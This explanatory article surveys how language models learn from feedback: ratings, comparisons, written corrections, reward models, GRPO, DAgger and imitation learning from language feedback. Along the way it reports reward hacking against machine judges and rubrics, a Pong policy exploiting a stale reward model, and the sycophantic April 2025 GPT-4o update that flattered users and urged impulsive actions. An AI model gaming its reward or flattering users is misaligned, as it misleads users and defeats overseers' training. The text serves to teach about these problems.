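# Interactive feedback in AI training: correcting a model's mistakes and training it to ask for help

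## How models learn from feedback

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model has absorbed a great deal but does not yet behave like an assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may extend the pattern with "What is the capital of Germany?" instead of answering.

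The second stage, post-training, usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model continues to predict tokens, now on examples of questions with good answers. Training with feedback comes next and runs in a loop. The model answers a prompt, a person or machine judges the answer, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make favoured answers more likely. The adjusted model then answers more prompts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions. The person who supervises it and gives it feedback is the overseer, and a program or AI model in that role is a machine judge.

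The loop took its modern form in work by OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which was better. From 900 of these choices, made in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which nobody had a formula for scoring. OpenAI applied the same idea to language in InstructGPT (2022), collecting comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe published by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million compared pairs. Lambert recounts that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then merging their skills into one model.

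### One mistake, five kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks for a short Python program that lists the whole numbers below n. For n = 5 the user wants 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model writes:

```
def numbers_below(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
```

This returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Python's `range` already stops one short of its upper limit, so the "+ 1" is the whole of the error. An overseer could respond in any of these ways:

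| Kind of feedback | What the overseer supplies |
|---|---|
| Rating | "Fail", or a score of 0 |
| Comparison | "Program B is better than this one" |
| Marked line | A mark against the second line |
| Written critique | "Don't include n. `range` stops before its limit, so drop the + 1." |
| Rewritten program | The same function, with `range(1, n)` |

A rating only scores an output, and a comparison only picks the better of two. The other three rows are corrections, which give feedback on what is wrong, where it is wrong, or how to fix it. Text feedback is a correction or critique in readable words, and it doesn't have to come from a person. For example, a failing software test can print "for n = 5, expected [1, 2, 3, 4], got [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]". *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), which uses nearly the same program as an illustration, points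 out that many coding environments already produce such messages, but the usual training methods use only the pass-or-fail score.

A bare "fail" doesn't distinguish this program from one that crashes or one that counts backwards. Comparisons also leave out information. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let Me Teach You* that judging A better than B carries little information about the quality of either, or about how to improve them. If the overseer prefers a program that differs from this one only by including the missing "+ 1", the comparison is almost a correction. If the preferred program builds its list with a loop, the overseer might have chosen it for the loop, the variable names or the right answer, and one choice doesn't show which. Both programs may even be wrong, since the winner only has to be better than the loser.

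More information does not guarantee more learning, at least in people. Borges and colleagues draw on education research, where a 1996 review by Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback harmed the learner's performance in 38% of the cases analysed. With language models, training must also get the information into the weights. A model can train directly on a rewritten program as an example, but a critique contains no target to copy and no number to maximise. In most methods, the model therefore reads the critique, tries again, and trains on the better attempt. *Imitation learning from language feedback* is one such method. This approach is plausible because models often correct a wrong first attempt after reading a critique, as *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) observes.

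The kinds of feedback also differ in the time and skill they require. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on average to make a comparison. Someone who rewrites the program has to know Python. Developers mix these kinds of feedback in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions of a model. Meta's annotators answered set questions about a reply, ranked alternative replies, and rewrote poor ones.

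### Turning judgements into scores

Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer. Developers run the model's code against tests and record a pass or a fail, which they call a verifiable reward. Mathematics problems with known answers work the same way. No such test exists for tact in a letter of condolence, so people have to judge it, and training needs far more judgements than people can supply. In the 2017 experiments, overseers gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

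A reward model fills the gap. This is a second model that learns to predict overseers' ratings or comparisons and then scores the policy's outputs in their place. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, then

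P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference a − b. If the corrected program scores 2 and the faulty one scores 1, the difference is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, the model predicts that an overseer will prefer the corrected program 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win.

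To train the reward model, developers show it pairs that overseers have judged and adjust its weights to make the overseers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the overseer's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the overseer chose the corrected program and 1.31 if the overseer chose the faulty one, so a choice the model rated unlikely changes its weights much more.

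Real people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, but the formula implies that overseers hardly ever err when one answer is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a response was random. Some information is also lost before training starts. Lambert describes an early interface at Anthropic where annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they preferred.

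Reinforcement learning uses scores to update the policy. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm makes each token more likely in answers that score above average and less likely in answers that score below average. This repeats over many batches, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the running example. One passes its tests and scores 1, while three fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. The simplest form of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method, subtracts this average from each score, giving the passing program a weight of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The −0.25 applies to every token of a failing program, to the harmless word "return" as much as to the "+ 1". The difference between good and bad tokens emerges only over many attempts. If all four programs fail, every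 weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

### Why feedback goes stale

On-policy feedback is feedback on outputs that the current policy produced. Lambert notes that the term is used strictly in reinforcement learning, where the outputs must come from the most recent version of the policy, and more loosely when collecting comparisons, where they can come from a closely related model.

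Suppose that after a few rounds the policy has stopped writing "n + 1" and begun to print the list where it should return it. An overseer's old verdicts on the "+ 1" have little bearing on the new mistake. A reward model fitted to the old programs still scores the new ones, but only by extrapolating. Because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, the policy tends to find programs that get higher scores than they deserve.

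When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless volleys. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. The problem persists in commercial systems. When Nie and colleagues tested version 12 of Meta's chat model on conversations from users, their reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal conversations the figure was only 43.7%. In a live trial, the share of users who engaged barely changed, and those who did engaged 2.9% less. The team afterwards treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

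A reward model trained only on the first policy's behaviour may become unreliable, so researchers usually keep collecting feedback during training. *PrefPI* (2026) compares a new method for steering policies into unfamiliar behaviour with two existing methods that rely on a learned reward model. For those two, the researchers updated the reward model in every round with newly collected preferences to avoid this problem. Feedback is therefore a recurring expense, and it is specific to the model in training, as Arbital's *Efficient feedback* stressed early on. Lambert puts a small contract for human comparisons at around $500,000, with deliveries in weekly batches.

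Fresh feedback is not always better, however. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) examined direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that pairs of answers from a different model sometimes helped more than pairs from the policy itself. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their preferred answers from a large outside model and their rejected ones from a small outside model, on the theory that a clear contrast matters more than where the answers come from. The case for fresh feedback seems strongest when a policy trains for a long time against a learned reward model, because errors in the scores then have time to build up.

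### Two meanings of "asking for feedback"

Query selection means choosing which examples an overseer labels so that the model learns the most from each label, which is useful if labels cost money and lose value with time. It is the core of a field called active learning, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists its use for reward models among the ways reward modelling is moving beyond fixed datasets. Christiano and colleagues used a simple version in 2017. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they meant to show, and sent overseers the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In the running example, a selection rule might skip a thousand programs that all the reward models score alike and send a person one that they score differently. The person's answer goes into the training data and changes the weights, even if nobody is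 waiting for that program.

A clarification request is a question that a model asks during a task to get information it lacks. For example, if a user requests a program that lists "the whole numbers below n", the model could ask whether the list should start at 0 or 1. The user's reply affects only this program and does not change the model's weights. Whether to ask depends on the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the model gets the answer before acting. The question only takes up the user's time if their existing code makes the starting point obvious, but it is worth the interruption if a wrong guess would corrupt a payroll.

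Selecting training examples and asking users for help can overlap. A developer may save users' replies and train on them later, and may also use training to teach a model when to ask. But success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. A model may never ask its user a question even if a selection rule picked excellent training examples for it, and it may learn to ask sensible questions from examples that its developers picked at random.

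### What is in dispute

Some people think simple ratings and comparisons are enough, because they are cheap and can be gathered in such huge numbers that repetition makes up for how little information each one contains. Others think overseers should correct mistakes, because a model told to "drop the + 1" need not discover that fix by trial and error. A third view is that models should ask for feedback where an answer would teach or help them most. The second and third views are compatible, and either may be right for some tasks and wrong for others. Much depends on five questions. Does a correction teach a model more than a rating, given its extra cost? Does choosing what to label beat choosing at random? Do models recognise when they need help? Can people give accurate corrections and answers, particularly on work they could not do themselves? What happens when a learner chooses its own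 supervision, and so influences which of its mistakes people see?

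## The view that simple ratings are enough

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that many of the Meta researchers who built the open language model of that name at first preferred written examples to ratings, because an example gives the model more information. The project changed their minds. They collected about a million comparisons and found reinforcement learning on them highly effective for the time and money it took. For safety training, they collected only a few thousand written examples from annotators before switching entirely to comparisons. By then, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

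The case for simple feedback rests mostly on the difference between writing answers and comparing them. Even proficient annotators write very differently from one another, and a model that imitates them learns from the careless examples as well as the good ones. The quality of the best annotators' writing also limits what the model can learn. People are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers, and they can compare answers that none of them could have written.

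### Cheap verdicts from many people

Overseers can give a verdict in seconds, and verdicts are easy to combine. Suppose each overseer picks the better of two programs 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of five overseers is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. Rewritten programs can't be combined this way, because 25 people may fix the same bug in 25 incompatible ways, and averaging their edits wouldn't produce a working program. The benefit of adding overseers does depend on their mistakes being independent, though. If most overseers prefer flattery, adding more makes the majority more likely to favor it.

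Simple feedback also takes little time or expertise to give. For most of the tasks Christiano and colleagues tested, between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts was enough. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were equally useful for training. Comparisons also stay valid longer than scores, as Arbital notes. An essay that earned nine out of ten when the model was weak may deserve a five once the model writes well, so overseers would have to keep adjusting their scale.

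### Judging what one could not write

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research plan, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They wanted systems capable of something like move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An overseer who corrected the program move by move might well have corrected that one, whereas scoring only wins and losses would have rewarded it.

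The argument depends on credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions led to a result. An overseer can judge a result without knowing which move was wrong or what would have been better, as they would need to know to correct it. Reinforcement learning then finds better moves by trial and error. Leike and colleagues therefore expect that copying people will not usually produce strongly superhuman performance. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, which can be as hard to check as to answer, although asking for an explanation as well usually makes checking easier. They also see no objection to hints from an overseer who has some insight into which actions matter.

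According to Arbital, imitation also limits what a system can learn. If training rewards only resemblance to a human answer, any other answer earns nothing, however good it is. The system therefore never learns to outperform its reviewers on questions it finds easy, or to admit that it doesn't know some common-sense fact.

Judging may be easier than producing for models too. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a reward model on comparisons, then using it to train the policy, usually works better than training the policy directly on the same comparisons. This is surprising because the reward model contains no information that was not already in the comparisons. The paper proves that the two methods lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, then uses experiments with small summarisation models to look for the condition that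 fails in practice. The best-supported explanation was that a good reward model is simpler to learn than a good policy. Once training has found a simple reward model, it only has to search among the policies that the reward model would rate highly.

The ceiling argument is strong against copying but weaker against corrections in general. A rewritten program reflects the overseer's level of skill, whereas a critique such as "drop the + 1" only has to be right about one flaw, and the policy may apply it to a program that the critic could not have written. Also, not everyone recognises good work on sight, and the accuracy of human feedback on difficult tasks is an empirical question.

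### Verdicts without a person for each one

Today the view relies much less on human raters. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason almost entirely from verifiable rewards. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. The developers skipped instruction tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. During training, the model began to check its work and try alternatives without being shown how. DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions often leave those steps out.

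However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. The resulting model followed instructions better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6% on one benchmark) but scored only 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and the finished model, R1, reached 79.8%. The examples therefore helped too, mostly with the form of the answers, while much of the mathematical skill came from training on pass-or-fail scores.

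A pass-or-fail score can work better than a more detailed one. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with the option of answering "none". The version that only imitated examples learned what a counterexample looks like and confidently produced false ones. Reinforcement learning with partial credit rewarded a half-right guess more than "none". With a pass-or-fail score, a wrong guess and "none" earned the same, and the model learned to abstain when it was unsure. The researchers limit this conclusion to the kind of partial credit they used.

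When no program can check the answer, a language model can rate it in place of a human. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes how to do this for summaries. The researchers give a language model some instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, and ask which summary is better, "1" or "2". The probabilities the model assigns to the two digits, such as 0.8 and 0.2, become the label. The instructions can be a simple question or resemble the detailed guidelines that human annotators receive.

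Those guidelines can also be general principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against a written list of principles. Developers can change what the judge rewards by editing the list, without hiring people to relabel the data. But the method combines ratings with a form of correction. As the *Llama 2* report summarises it, a model ranks answers in place of human raters, and the model's own critiques and revisions replace human-written examples.

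Machine judges are easier to fool than software tests. DeepSeek built a reward model for helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model judging each pair four times. It used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) documents the same problem in fiction writing. With a fixed rubric (a list of criteria) and a fixed judge, the training score climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's stories did not consistently rise. The researchers' remedy still uses simple feedback. They have the model compare its own outputs with one another, arguing that comparisons are harder to game than absolute scores.

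### How group-based training works

DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in a version that does more than subtract the group's average from each score. One round goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek used 16 per question.
2. **Score.** A checker or judge gives each answer a score r.
3. **Compare.** The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's advantage: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
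4. **Update.** Training applies each answer's advantage to all of its tokens. A limit on how far each token's probability can usefully move, called clipping, keeps one lucky group from changing the policy too much.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the program that lists the numbers below n, and two pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets about −0.58. If six of the eight pass, each pass gets about +0.58 and each fail about −1.73, since the rarer outcome always gets the larger weight.

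An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. Over R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, each with 512 answers, DeepSeek scored about 5.3 million answers by rule, too many for people to have written corrections for.

### When every answer scores alike

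GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group of answers. For pass-or-fail scores, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the strength of the signal as √(k(G − k)) / G, where G is the number of answers in the group and k is the number that are correct. With eight answers, the strength is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is correct, and zero when all or none are correct.

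The chance of such a unanimous group is easy to work out. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(all alike) = p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight attempts per group and a 1% success rate, the chance that all eight succeed is negligible, and the chance that all eight fail is 0.99^8, or about 0.92. The policy therefore learns nothing from about 92% of its groups.

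| Success rate per attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |

The table also applies to easy tasks, since a 99% success rate wastes as many groups as a 1% rate. Real training can waste more groups than the average success rate suggests. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on grade-school word problems, with four attempts at each problem forming a group. At the model's starting accuracy of about 25%, the formula predicts that 32% of groups will be unanimous. In 800 logged groups the figure was 69%, because the model always failed many problems and always solved many others. After 200 steps its accuracy had risen only from 25.5% to 28.4%.

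One reply from people who favour simple ratings is to take more samples, and the same experiment supports it. With groups of eight, accuracy reached 81.7%. The researchers also kept groups of four and changed only the scoring, giving every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1 regardless of the other answers in the group. Accuracy then reached 73.8% without richer feedback. Gains of this size may not carry over to other tasks. The starting accuracy was low for a 2026 model on such problems, so part of what the model learned may have been how to present an answer. In a separate analysis, the +1/−1 method raised the success rate on a single attempt by 11.9 points, but raised the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points. Most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve.

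Another reply is to choose tasks of the right difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, describes a training run whose reward stayed flat for 156 steps because the task was much too hard for the model. It recommends starting with tasks the model sometimes solves and making them harder as it improves. A wider range of prompts can also help. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned nothing from 30 safety prompts but began to learn when the researchers supplied 1,000. They suspect that the model had been giving eight equally good refusals to each harmful request, but they did not report how often all eight responses received the same score.

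Better pretrained models help because they start with a higher success rate. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified learner. Training succeeds if the learner picks the right approach often enough at the start. Otherwise it may settle on a poor approach that only sometimes reaches the right answer, because a pass-or-fail check rewards any correct answer, however the learner reached it. This helps explain why a method that fails on one model can work on its successor.

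Models can also make progress on some problems that seem too hard for them. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined prompts that other researchers had classed as unlearnable and found that models did improve on them, at about a third of the usual rate. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied problems that a model fails to solve for many steps and then suddenly starts solving. Shortly before this change, the model's failed answers tend to show more uncertainty in their opening tokens, as if several ways of starting were still open. The researchers penalised those failures more than the others, which provided a training signal even when every answer in a group was wrong. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025.

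These replies work for tasks that a model rarely solves, but they help less with tasks it never solves. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) collected problems on which a model had failed all 64 attempts. Discarding unanimous groups or reordering the problems cannot help when every group is unanimous. The researchers instead gave the model the first part of a teacher's solution and let it finish, which produced a mixture of passes and fails. This method still uses pass-or-fail scores, but the decisive information came from the partial solution. Hübotter and colleagues see such stalled groups as a reason to train on error messages.

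### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of this assumes that the scores reward the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, trained partly on users' ratings, and withdrew it within days. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

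The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company had long used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies to help shape the model. It wrote that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The resulting replies were supportive but disingenuous. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy, let more users test new versions before release, and give people more control over the model's personality.

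The second account, of 2 May, was more specific. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI called often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes.

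OpenAI missed the problem before release because none of the automated evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The evaluation results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the evaluation and trial results, and released the model because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call".

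OpenAI then changed its process so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the user trials looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its user trials, sometimes offer an early version to volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

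### What users reward

The binary form of the feedback was probably not the main fault. OpenAI describes all its reward signals as ratings of the model's responses, including the primary one that had restrained sycophancy. The update shifted influence from one source of ratings to another. Written feedback could also have rewarded flattery, because a user who enjoys it could write "I love how supportive this is" as easily as click a thumbs-up. The binary form did make the problem harder to see, because a thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same as one for a pleasant answer. Asking users whether they liked the model could not expose the error either, because their answers reflected the same preference.

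Later research supports this reading. In a 2026 study for Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three public collections of human comparisons. A machine judge scored how far each answer agreed with the user. It had matched human majority labels on 92% of a test sample. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

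| Collection | Who compared the answers | Overall gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

All three collections record which answer people preferred, but they differ widely in how much they reward misplaced agreement. The worst result comes from the website's visitors, whose situation is closest to that of ChatGPT's users. The collections also differ in their questions and in the models that produced the answers, so the people are not the only possible cause. A cleaner test would be to train one model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and another on the same users' written comments.

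*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn a modest bias into a large one. In its idealised model of training, the original probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees half the time before training. If agreeing has a reward of 1 and correcting the user has a reward of 0, the trained model agrees 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Under gentle training, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief before training hardly changes.

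In this account, optimisation amplifies an existing bias. If people's comparisons favour agreement, the reward model learns to favour it too. A software test with the same bias would be a faulty test. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreement by the smallest amount that stops sycophancy from growing. The corrected reward is still a single number, so overseers don't need to write corrections.

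Replacing users with a machine judge does not remove the risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with GRPO against rubrics that stressed these values, and found 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than with rubrics that played them down. Values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. OpenAI had suspected that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

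## The view that overseers should correct mistakes

Suppose a model calculates a household's tax bill in 50 steps and gets the wrong total because step 17 subtracts an allowance that step 9 had already subtracted. An overseer who has found the error can mark the answer "fail" or tell the model about step 17. People who favour corrections think it is wasteful to only mark the answer "fail", because the overseer has already found the mistake and the rating doesn't include its location. This argument is weaker if the overseer already has the right total and can quickly reject the answer without looking for the mistake.

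### How much a correction can tell a model

In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A pass-or-fail rating carries at most one bit, and less when the result was predictable. If the model fails 99% of the time, a rating carries about 0.08 bits on average. Identifying the faulty step among 50 carries log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, if each step was equally likely to be the faulty one. If the overseer also picks one fix out of 1,000 equally plausible ones, that adds about 10 bits.

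A rating also doesn't show which part of a long output earned it, so a "fail" also counts against the 16 correct steps before the error. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a library for training language models, recommends adjusting fewer parameters in reinforcement learning because this kind of training extracts only about one bit per attempt.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much difference the type of feedback can make. In one example, which resembles a combination lock, a solution has L steps with S options each, and only one sequence is right. The last column below applies their formulas to five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

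| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The right version of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

With pass-or-fail feedback, the learner may have to try every combination. If it knows where the first error is, it can solve the steps one at a time, with at most ten tries for each.

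The proof assumes that the learner can identify which solutions the feedback rules out, that the right solution is among its candidates, and that the feedback is not systematically misleading. This learner also improves by reading feedback, without any change to a model's weights. The difficulty figures are for a learner that may have to rule out every alternative. A pretrained model already favors plausible steps, so the real gap between ratings and corrections should be much smaller than 100,000 to 50.

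The number of bits in feedback is also only an upper limit on what a learner can gain from it. A long critique of the tax calculation's layout contains plenty of information but would not fix the total. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, tries to explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, when pretraining gets a signal from every token and so should be far more efficient by a count of bits. Its explanation is that the single bit of reward is entirely about success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern words that hardly affect the outcome. It adds that training a model to copy its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though copying also gives a signal on every token.

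The same essay includes the caveat that so few bits are enough only when the model can nearly do the task already. Corrections may therefore be useful on tasks where the model is further from success, provided that the extra bits are about the task, as they are in "Step 17 is wrong".

### DAgger: correcting the learner where it goes wrong

An older argument for correction comes from robotics. A robot can learn to drive by copying recordings of a human driver, but its own actions determine what it sees next. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, where the human never went, the recordings contain no example of how to get back. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything in the recordings.

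Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. An expert performs the task, and training produces a first policy that copies the expert's actions.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each situation the policy reached.
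4. The new examples join all the earlier ones in a single pool, and training produces a new policy from the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps whichever policy does best in testing.

The expert may also choose some of the actions in step 2, so that a weak early policy doesn't waste the round in situations it can't recover from.

The benefit shows up in how errors accumulate. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the policy's error rate per step, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Compared with the expert, the expected extra cost is at most

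- T²ε for plain copying, with ε measured in the situations the expert reaches;
- uTε plus a constant for DAgger after enough rounds, with ε measured in the situations the learner reaches.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task.

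For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit for plain copying is 100² × 0.01 = 100 bad steps, which allows every step to go wrong. A policy that never recovered from its first mistake would spend about 37 of the 100 steps off course, on average. With DAgger and u = 1, the limit is 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step, plus the constant. The squared growth is easier to see when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the number of steps that the policy that never recovers spends off course, from about 5 in a task of 100 steps to about 19 in a task of 200.

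The guarantee depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn sends the robot over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's limit is no better than that of plain copying. The two error rates are also measured in different situations, and 1% may be harder to reach in the odd situations a policy creates for itself than on the expert's route.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space. A policy that copied a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were all similar and gave no practice in recovering from mistakes. DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training, and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because the program always jumped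 well before reaching them. DAgger's policy learned to free itself and covered about 3,000 units of a stage roughly 4,250 units long.

Language models have the same weakness as the copying robot, because each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. The third experiment, on reading handwritten words, is the most similar, because the program used its guess at one letter to help it read the next. The program reached 83.6% accuracy when it was always given the correct previous letter during training, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain was modest, but only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses.

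DAgger requires a lot of work from the expert. In the racing game, each round produced about 1,000 situations, and the expert had to label each one with the right action. Some later methods reduce this work by letting the robot decide when to hand over control.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at New York University and several other institutions developed a method that needs only a written critique. They called it imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. One round has five steps:

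1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions.
4. A test or a machine judge picks the revision that best follows the critique.
5. Training makes the policy more likely to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

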